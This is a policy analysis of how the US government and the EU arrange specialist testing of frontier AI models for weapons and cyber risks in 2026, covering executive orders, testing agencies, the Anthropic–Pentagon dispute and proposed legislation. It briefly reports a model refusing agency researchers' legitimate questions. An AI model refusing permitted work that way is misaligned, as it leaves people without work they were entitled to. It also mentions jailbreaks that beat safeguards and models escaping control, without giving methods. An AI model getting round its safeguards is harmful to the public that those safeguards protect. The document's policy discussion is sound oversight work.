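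### An order about hacking

Three days before the memorandum, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed several agencies to build a classified benchmark for models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

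The order does not mention CBRN weapons. General-purpose models that are very good at hacking are probably good at science too, so a cyber benchmark may cover most of the models that worry biologists. But it could exclude a specialised model that can design proteins but can't hack. The order also doesn't require a CBRN test of the models that qualify.

The testing centre has only a small role in this process. The agencies had to consult Commerce, through NIST, when they designed it, but the NSA director does not have to consult NIST about individual models. A May draft had left Commerce out, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

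The draft would also have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the final order allows up to 30. Biden had allowed 30 days for a first nuclear and radiological evaluation alone. An evaluation that long would leave no time to fix anything before the partners received the model.

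### A framework known from leaks

The order also asked for a voluntary framework, due within 60 days, under which developers could submit their models. The White House met the deadline but did not publish the framework. The order had classified the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. An official defended the decision in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), saying that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

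Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended briefings on 4 August. According to their accounts in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework:

- covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition
- excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download
- limits employees' access to a model during the review
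- requires high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses the model
- involves officials from various parts of the administration, with no single office in charge

The storage rules and logs should make theft harder, but it is unclear whether the framework sets a date for deleting the model. Involving several offices could bring in NNSA or the Department of Homeland Security when they are needed for a particular model, but also makes it harder to find out who approved a release.

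Excluding open models is odd if the aim is to prevent CBRN misuse. Nobody can recall an open model, so testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. The government can still test an open model after release, but by then attackers can download it too.

Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This lets specialists test something close to what the public will get, but they get involved when changes are most expensive. NIST's draft guidance on misuse had instead suggested bringing experts in during training.

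Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that they had not seen the details of the framework before the briefing. Companies without an invitation had to decide whether to volunteer without being able to read about the process. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry still did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were.

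*White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules". He has a point about the rules, because although publishing the threshold might reveal which abilities the NSA fears most, publishing a description of who may take part would not.

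US testing is also not entirely voluntary. In June, the government put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, according to Forlini. It then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before the company could offer them again. The Congressional Research Service also says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

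The testing agreements are not known to let the government block a model, but it evidently has other ways to do so. This makes specialists' warnings more valuable, because officials can act on them. It also gives officials wide discretion, and a developer that saw what happened to Anthropic may find a voluntary request hard to refuse.

### The centre's money and leadership

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, receives $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The contract that lets the centre order chemical and biological benchmarks from Signature Science is worth up to $3 million, nearly a third of its annual funding. IFP, a think tank, wants Congress to provide at least $84 million a year, roughly the British budget.

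The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also serving as the centre's acting director.

The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. The Associated Press does not give a reason, and the White House did not respond to its specific questions about the centre. The centre may have been told to stop, or it may have stopped because it lost staff. DualChem, the chemistry benchmark, was released in October, but the public learned the results from the contractor, Scale AI.

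The White House has become more involved in the centre's work. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with Commerce.

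In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts are consistent, but both rely on unnamed sources. Neither shows that anyone in the White House changed or suppressed a finding about a model. Some critics fear this could happen, and the halt in publishing makes it hard to tell whether it has.

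Informal reporting can fail even if everyone involved is honest. If a chemist on loan from a national laboratory finds that a new model gives dangerous advice, the warning might go to the acting director, to Kratsios or to Cairncross, and each might assume that one of the others will call the company. NIST itself advises companies, under Govern 2.1, to settle roles and lines of communication in advance.

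### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October, and its report is due within 120 days of that date, by 12 February 2027. The force also asked the president's council of science advisers to study AI risks. One of the study's three subjects is biosecurity and dual-use applications, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). This brings biological weapons back into a policy that the June order had confined to hacking. Chemical and nuclear risks could come under "dual-use applications", but they aren't a separate subject.

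Clayton oversees the agencies that collect intelligence on which groups are trying to build weapons. Developers cannot learn this from their own tests. However, these agencies are used to working in secret. The list of members in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* includes the vice president, the defence secretary and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, but nobody from NNSA or CAISSI.

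One of the task force's vice chairs, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, is to build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. This would help with CBRN risks if, for example, a report of a jailbreak that produced nerve agent advice quickly reached a chemist. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force's leaders warned companies that late notification would "not be tolerated". But the leaders did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting, and the charter reportedly leaves open whether notification should become a legal duty.

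The task force also oversees the voluntary White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls in areas such as biosecurity and chemical threats, a team to check that the controls work, and an external auditor, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have a board committee review compliance by that date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

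These dates are firmer than anything in the original announcement, but each company hires its own auditor. An ordinary audit firm can check that a biological classifier is switched on and that somebody reads its warnings, but it would need a weapons specialist to judge whether the classifier screens for the right things. In the nuclear domain, that specialist would probably need a security clearance.

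On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own task force, which includes the FBI, on criminal and other unlawful uses of AI. The task force will be the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). This may eventually make it clearer whom a company should contact if it finds a suspected weapons project among its users.

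### Anthropic and the Pentagon

During 2026, the US government tested Anthropic's models, bought them, stopped buying them, and fought the company in two courts. The dispute began over limits on military use. According to TechRadar's *US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic*, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for autonomous weapons and surveillance, and Anthropic would not drop certain restrictions from its contracts.

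| Date in 2026 | Event | Government's role |
|---|---|---|
| February | Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | Customer |
| 3 March | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws | Opponent |
| By early May | The Pentagon signs seven other AI companies for its classified networks, while CAISI has a renegotiated testing agreement with Anthropic | Customer and evaluator |
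| June | The government puts export controls on two Claude models, then helps to secure them | Regulator and evaluator |
| 27 August | A California court rejects one of Hegseth's two designations | Opponent |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the other | Opponent |
| 29 September | Anthropic signs the White House accord | Partner |

The California judge called the first designation "illegal and baseless" and found that it was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The Washington court reached a different result by two votes to one, largely because it applied a different law. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the other covers "any person", so the majority did not require hostile intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion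 Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority also concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements about AI safety.

Anthropic has challenged the second ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In the meantime, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its contracts.

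The court found Hegseth's decision reasonable partly because the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic later resolved the problem. The episode still matters for safeguard design, because a refusal that an NNSA tester would count as a success can look like a defect to another part of the government that wants to use the product.

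National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the ruling may allow the government to use FASCSA against any domestic supplier whose restrictions interfere with its operations. If so, developers might worry that a strict chemical filter could one day count against them if a defence laboratory finds it inconvenient. The obvious remedy is a separate, less restricted version for vetted government scientists, and the case is a reason to agree on it before a contract starts.

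It is less clear whether the dispute affected CBRN testing. Hegseth's designation did not directly stop NNSA's work, because the designation applies to the Pentagon's supply chain and NNSA belongs to the Energy Department. Trump's February instruction applied more widely, and the outcome of the Energy Department's review of its Anthropic contracts is not public. Commerce's testing relationship with Anthropic evidently continued, since CAISI's agreement with the company was still in place in May.

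NSA's position is more awkward because it is part of the Pentagon, which has declared Anthropic a risk, and its director decides whether Anthropic's models are "covered" under the June order. He may well judge fairly, but if he decided that a Claude model needed a long review, outsiders could not tell whether the reason was the model itself or the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic.

There is no public evidence that the dispute stopped any CBRN test, but this is weak reassurance because NNSA's results on Claude were secret anyway.

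Despite the dispute, one government may still be able to be both evaluator and customer. Anthropic kept its testing agreement during the court cases and signed an accord with the White House four days after losing one of them. The courts were also willing to examine the government's motives, but they could do this because Hegseth had made a formal decision that Anthropic could challenge. A company would find it much harder to challenge an unfavourable conclusion in a classified evaluation, or an informal suggestion that it delay a release.

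### The case for closeness to the White House

Some people told the Associated Press that the centre will gain from working more closely with the White House, because it could become more prominent and perhaps get more money. The argument is plausible because the centre is a small office in the Commerce Department, and a company may take its warning about a dangerous model more seriously if the president's staff have read it. The export controls in June show how much pressure the White House can apply.

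The benefits of White House involvement are still mostly hypothetical. The centre's allocation was $10 million in November, seven months after Lutnick invited the White House to help run it. A president's attention can also shift elsewhere or bring unwelcome changes, and the centre has reason to want stability after losing two directors in a year.

Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make AI policy. Experts can have this independence while working for a government. UK AISI also sits within a ministry, and it has continued to publish. An elected official still has to decide what to do about a dangerous model. The risk is that the same official also influences whether the model is found to be dangerous.

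Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, thinks the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy and executive discretion. He thinks this overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights, and that the government should explain such decisions in public because they affect everybody.

Toh's first point applies less to CBRN weapons than to most AI risks, because weapons are a national security matter by any definition. But a centre with $10 million has to choose what to test, and the secure facilities and cleared staff for one secret evaluation could cost as much as several public tests of how chatbots treat consumers. The security approach can also neglect CBRN risks, since the June order is entirely about security but leaves them out.

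### What has to stay secret

Weapon details and test questions have to stay secret, but most of what the public lacked in 2026 was of a different kind:

| Information | Should the government publish it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon details, test questions and correct answers | No | They could help an attacker, and published questions spoil the test |
| Methods that defeated a safeguard | No, at least until the developer has fixed the weakness | Others could copy them |
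| The threshold for a "covered" model | Probably not | It shows what the government fears, and a developer could aim just below it |
| Which models it tested, when, and for which domains | Yes | An attacker learns almost nothing |
| The general result | Usually, after a delay | Buyers and researchers need it, but it may point to a weak model |
| Who made the decision, and whether they followed the specialists' advice | Yes | It concerns the conduct of officials and executives |
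| Rules on who can take part and how long the government keeps a model | Yes | Companies need them in order to decide whether to take part |

The general result is the hardest of these. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public. The comparison is useful up to a point, but attackers might use published AI test results to choose which chatbot to try, a risk that publishing crash data doesn't carry.

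Silence can reveal the same thing. If the centre announced "no serious concerns" about nine models and published nothing about the tenth, attackers would reasonably guess that the tenth was worth a closer look. To avoid this, the centre could report on every model a fixed time after its release, perhaps six months, and describe the result in a few broad categories. By then the developer would have had time to repair the weaknesses, and might have replaced the model. The delay would make the reports less useful to a hospital choosing a chatbot today, but they could still show which companies tend to release models with serious problems.

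Publishing nuclear results requires more caution. If NNSA confirms that a model's plausible weapon design is dangerous, it reveals that the design is at least partly right. NNSA could instead publish only the date of the test and whether the developer had completed the changes NNSA requested, which would still be more than the public now knows about Claude.

Defenders of the current secrecy could argue that the Biden administration was not very open either. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. But the centre did publish some evaluations in those years, and Biden's memorandum assigning the work was public. Trump's order was also public, but the framework that companies have to follow is unpublished.

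Someone outside the executive branch still needs to check the part of the testing that remains secret. The June order does not require a report to Congress, but committees with cleared staff could ask for one and compare NNSA's findings with companies' system cards. They could also find out whether the White House had overruled a specialist, which the public may never learn from a test result.

This may become more likely in 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and have promised to investigate AI companies. Members of both parties have also formed a House caucus on AI safety, which plans to use its contacts in industry and intelligence to assess the causes of AI incidents. But the Democrats also list chip exports, data centres and surveillance as subjects to investigate, and secret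 tests of AI for weapons risks are among the harder subjects to examine in a public hearing.

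## Proposals to make specialist involvement a legal duty

No US federal law requires an AI developer to let government specialists test a model before release. NIST's recommendation is voluntary, and Trump's June order states that its testing framework does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

Some members of Congress have wanted firmer rules for years. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Sen. Reed's office, describes a 2024 plan for federal oversight of biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks from the most advanced models. By the start of December 2026, Congress had passed neither that plan nor any of its successors. The current proposals differ mostly in who would check the models and whether the checkers could stop a release.

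### Examiners inside the companies

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a short policy paper that circulated in November 2026, would give government specialists the largest role. The paper is unsigned, so readers cannot tell what interest its writers have in the outcome.

Under this plan, NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write a common hazard scale for AI models, with required safeguards at each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

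Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models. They would review the safeguards while the company was still building them. This would fix a weakness of existing testing agreements, which largely let the developer choose which model to hand over and when. The agencies could also use secret knowledge to set the levels and publish only the safeguards, much as NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs without the details behind it.

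However, the paper does not explicitly give the examiners power to stop a release. It also keeps them out of "business decisions", and a company could argue that a launch date is one. The penalties for concealing risks appear in a passage about AI for military and intelligence missions, so they may not apply to a public chatbot. The paper also does not name the agency that would employ the examiners or the body that would supervise them.

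Six months is probably also too short. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that no agreed methods exist for evaluating CBRN capability. The agencies could publish a scale on time, but examiners might still disagree about a model's level.

### Testing by the Energy Department or the NSA

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would put the testing in a single programme at the Energy Department. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to take part if their systems crossed a set threshold of computing power.

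The Energy Department is the natural choice for nuclear risks because it includes the National Nuclear Security Administration. It is a less obvious choice for biological risks because, although its laboratories employ biologists, the health agencies know more about outbreaks.

Developers would have to submit safety data and could not deploy a system without complying, according to CircleID's *U.S. Senators Push for Federal Oversight of Advanced AI Systems*. Complying seems to mean only taking part and handing over the information, so a developer that did both might still be free to release a model even if the results were alarming.

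The bill has made little progress. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* records that the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee in September 2025. By June 2026 it had two cosponsors and had not reached a floor debate. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and the senators will have to reintroduce it.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a more detailed bill on 10 November. Their American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release or after a substantial modification. Developers would also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to review the model and could take 30 more. Developers could generally deploy the model only if they carried out the NSA's recommendations.

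This proposal comes much closer to a veto. But if the government misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead, so an understaffed agency would approve models by default. The NSA's expertise is in signals intelligence and cybersecurity, so it would have to borrow people who understand nerve agents or viruses. MeriTalk lists chemical, biological and radiological weapons among the subjects of the review, but not nuclear weapons, a strange omission from a national security bill.

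### A centre for sharing intelligence

Rebecca Hersman, who led the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency under Biden, is more concerned with what developers and the government know about attackers. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) proposes an AI threat fusion centre, an office where different organisations pool information about threats, as they do in counterterrorism.

Hersman's main example is the government's action against Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which kept both models off the market from 12 to 30 June because of a jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow. She calls the episode a "pickup game" because the two sides had no shared set of facts and made up the rules as they went.

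She expects a similar crisis over biology to be harder to manage. Companies and the government have ways to exchange at least unclassified information about cyberattacks, which are common. No comparable channel exists for biological attacks, which are rare, and what the government knows about people who want biological weapons is highly classified. A company could find that its model had crossed a threshold without knowing whether anyone dangerous was likely to use it.

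Unlike a test before release, a fusion centre could help with this by responding to new information. An intelligence report about a group's plans, or a suspicious conversation that a developer had found, would presumably trigger its work. Specialists could compare the intelligence with the developer's findings, although only the developer's cleared employees could see the secret material. The centre would not need the power to stop a release if it could quickly warn an agency that had that power.

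The centre would impose a legal duty only if Congress required companies to report to it or agencies to answer them. *After Mythos*, a related plan from the think tank IAPS, recommends that the NSA extend its voluntary partnerships to AI developers. Voluntary sharing would be easier to start, but a company could withdraw when its information became embarrassing. Congress would also have to decide who supervised the centre, since a mistaken report about a scientist could do lasting harm.

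### Europe's duty without national security agencies

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still obey the Act.

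The Code requires signatories to assess four risks: CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the same four and a section on input from external experts.

Signatories are expected to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception matters for CBRN risks because suitable evaluators are scarce. Evaluators should get adequate access to the model, which can include a version with few safeguards.

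Evaluators do not need security clearances, and the Code does not rely on intelligence or weapons agencies. This suits the EU, where national security remains the responsibility of member states. It also makes the system easier for a small country or a university laboratory to join. But in the nuclear domain, uncleared evaluators may be unable to assess the most dangerous steps, a problem OpenAI also had with o1.

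The developer sends a report on the model to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, but does not need the office's approval before releasing the model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, fine its developer, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Companies can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts.

A developer can also follow the Code's structure without being safe. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, published a sample company framework drawn mainly from the Code's safety chapter, but warned that it did not believe the sample reduced risks to acceptable levels.

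### Who could stop a release?

Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review large developers and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. All other federal agencies would lose the power to suspend models.

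The judge could act only against a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons are not on that list, even though a chemical attack like Aum Shinrikyo's, which injured thousands, would easily meet the casualty test.

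Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design after its experience in June. But a court would provide an independent person who can ask the specialists for their reasons, which most of the other proposals lack. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would let the government act first in an emergency and face prompt judicial review afterwards. That order seems better for a biological threat, because a judge who needed a week to understand the evidence would not delay the response.

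| Proposal or law | What triggers the duty | Who checks | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| November framework | Developing one of the most advanced models | Federal examiners inside the company | None stated |
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | Computing power above a threshold | Energy Department | No deployment without compliance |
| Gottheimer and Lawler bill | First release or substantial modification of a covered model | NSA | Release generally depends on following its recommendations |
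| EU AI Act and Code | Systemic risk | Developer, independent evaluators and the AI Office | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Size of the model and the developer | Registered outside evaluators | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |

### Is a model like plutonium or a pathogen?

Politicians often compare AI with older technologies. Gioino (2026) reports in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* that Hickenlooper would regulate frontier models like nuclear weapons and airplanes. Representative Ro Khanna wants a federal agency like those for nuclear power and aviation, according to *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026). The unsigned November framework is more specific, taking its hazard scale from the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and from biosafety levels, which set the precautions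 for laboratory work with different organisms.

Some features of nuclear and pathogen regulation carry over well to AI. In both fields, the government defines the hazard, and the precautions become stricter as the danger increases. Resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants can notice a habit of cutting corners that a visitor would miss. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register, and their staff undergo background checks. AI developers could likewise vet the scientists who use a model with looser biological safeguards, as Anthropic already does.

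The way nuclear regulators measure hazard is harder to copy for AI. The hazard category of a nuclear facility depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can measure. A model has no equivalent quantity. Claude Opus 4 passed one of Anthropic's biology tests and did alarmingly well on another. A model's hazard could also change quickly if somebody fine-tuned it, connected it to a new tool or found a better way to prompt it.

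Guarding a model is also different from guarding plutonium or a pathogen. Stolen plutonium leaves the stock short, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, so the company has to find the theft in its computer logs. Pathogens are a closer match because a small sample can grow into a large one, but growing it takes a laboratory and some skill, while copying a file requires neither.

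Biosafety levels are also mainly meant to keep organisms inside the laboratory, but a developer that launches a chatbot wants it to reach as many people as possible. The comparison therefore works best for protecting a model's weights and for testing before launch, and worst for the launch.

Semafor's opinion piece *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* notes that flying became safe through decades of regulation and technical progress, and that safety evaluations depend on knowledge from past mistakes. The November framework calls for testing its hazard levels against real incidents, but there have been few CBRN incidents to learn from. The agencies would have to use near misses, laboratory trials and intelligence, all of which are easier to dispute than evidence from a plane crash.

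Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers who have worked on nuclear power and environmental risk, argues that new dangers usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the useful remedies are less sweeping. For CBRN weapons, these might include guarding nuclear material and checking orders for synthetic DNA. These measures work whichever AI model an attacker uses, but they would be less effective against a state or a trained scientist with a laboratory, who may already have what they need.

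### Models that nobody can recall

Most of these designs assume that the developer still controls the model after release, which is not true of an open-weight model. People who download the weights can remove the safeguards by further training, so examiners would need to test what the model can do without those safeguards.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would let the Homeland Security Department order an AI system shut down after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would cover a system offered to others only if the operator had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A free open-weight model might never earn that much, and even if it did, its developer could not switch off the downloaded copies.

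A duty for open-weight models would have to apply before the weights are published. The EU applies its safety rules to open models with systemic risk, although it exempts smaller open models from some of its other requirements. The White House's voluntary framework does not cover open models.

Strict rules for open models would also disadvantage universities and small companies, which use these models because they can inspect and adapt them without permission. If equally capable weights are already public, blocking another release adds little safety. A specialist should therefore compare a new open model with those already available, as well as with a search engine.

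American law would not bind foreign developers who publish model weights abroad. IAPS estimates that Chinese AI is about seven or eight months behind the American frontier. If Chinese developers publish models as they catch up, a rule that only American companies obey would delay an attacker's access to a given ability by less than a year. If someone used the delay to prepare, it might be long enough to improve a vaccine stockpile or fix a weakness in DNA screening.

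Gottheimer's other proposal, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices. This could protect government data, but it would not stop a private person from downloading one of these models and asking it about pathogens.

### Small developers

A small company may have nobody with a security clearance, and a full government review could cost it more than it earns from the product. Most proposals therefore exempt small developers. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, has several tiers of requirements. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to produce transparency and incident reports. It would need an annual independent audit only if it also had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years.

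These limits would exempt most start-ups. But a company's size is a poor guide to CBRN risk, because a specialised biology model can need much less computing power than a general chatbot. A developer could also cheaply fine-tune somebody else's large model on dangerous material. Computing thresholds are easy to apply before training starts, but a law that relied on them alone could cover a low-risk chatbot and miss a specialised tool that designs toxins.

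The FRONTIER Act would leave audits to private verifiers. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, explains that a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license and oversee them and could raise the thresholds by rule. Small developers could share a verifier more easily than each could hire a weapons scientist. But Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews. A verifier could run unclassified tests and send only the worrying models to cleared specialists, if the agency had any available.

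Representative Pramila Jayapal would go much further and require every AI company to hold a public charter and get federal approval before releasing a high-risk system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the plan does not define "AI company". Depending on the definition, a two-person firm that adapts a model for hospital laboratories might need a charter.

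### The case against a duty

Finding and paying for specialists is the hardest part. In a hypothetical case where five companies each had eight resident examiners paid $250,000 a year, the total would be $10 million a year, as much as the Commerce Department's testing centre receives. Eight examiners per company could barely cover biology, chemistry, nuclear weapons, radiological weapons and cyber, and each nuclear scientist placed in an AI company would leave a national laboratory with one fewer.

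Delay also does harm, especially if a slow review holds back a model that is useful for medicine. A full 60-day review under the Gottheimer and Lawler bill would use up about a quarter of the American lead that IAPS estimates. The delays would not add up across releases if developers kept training the next model during each review. A stronger objection is that a fixed deadline encourages quick tests, while a serious evaluation of whether a model helps people make a weapon might need weeks of laboratory work.

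Conflicting rules would add further costs. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaces the differing state rules. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups asked Congress to set a minimum that states could exceed. For weapons risks, Londono has the better case, because a nerve agent is equally dangerous in every state and there are too few specialists for 50 separate reviews. His argument would be weak if Congress overrode state laws without a useful replacement.

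A legal duty could also end up serving the companies. Khan warns that the agencies would write the methods for measuring CBRN capability together with the firms whose models they test. The agencies can hardly avoid this, since those firms know the most about testing their models, but they could let outside scientists look for flaws in the tests before adopting them. Resident examiners may also become too sympathetic to the company staff they see every day, or hope to work for the company later. Bank regulators rotate their examiners for this reason, but rotation would be harder here because few people understand both pathogens and language models.

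The government could also abuse the power. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* claims that the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". The public record doesn't show that this happens regularly, and the clearest case in it is the June action against Anthropic. Still, that case shows why a company might fear an examiner who reports to the White House and prefer a judge.

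These objections apply more strongly to a badly designed duty than to legal duties in general. Brundage et al. (2026) found that outsiders lack reliable ways to check whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. Voluntary testing does not solve this problem, because developers with something to hide are the most likely to opt out.

### What Congress might pass

Senator Maggie Hassan will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027. After GAO's covert test of four chatbots, she promised to hold one of the committee's first hearings on AI risks, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). NHPR's *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026) reports that she also wants to bar companies from releasing new models without proving they have safeguards against use in planning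 violence or terrorism. She hopes to work with other committees on a joint package of laws.

The word "prove" could cause problems if it were read as requiring perfect safeguards. UK AISI had broken the safeguards of every system it had tested by December 2025, so such a law would block every model. A workable law would have to set a standard that a model can meet, such as a minimum number of hours an expert needs to get past its safeguards, and specify which specialists measure this.

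Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published six principles in October that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Trahan was still rewriting the FRONTIER Act in November, and Lau and colleagues report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* describes a dispute over whether the Senate should create a separate AI committee. A new committee could change who receives classified briefings, since it would need staff with security clearances.

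Passing the bill will be difficult because Democrats will have 56 Senate seats and need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. Trump could then veto it. Overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, as Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Even if every Democrat agreed, this would require 11 Republican senators and, by Lau and colleagues' count, 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks Congress has a better chance with narrow measures that both parties like, or with provisions attached to must-pass bills.

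Weapons may be one of the easier subjects for such a compromise. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, said he was working with Amy Klobuchar and John Thune on a bill about catastrophic "biological or nuclear threats", Semafor reported. The senators had not published a draft at the time. If the final bill covered only those two threats, it would leave out chemical and radiological weapons.
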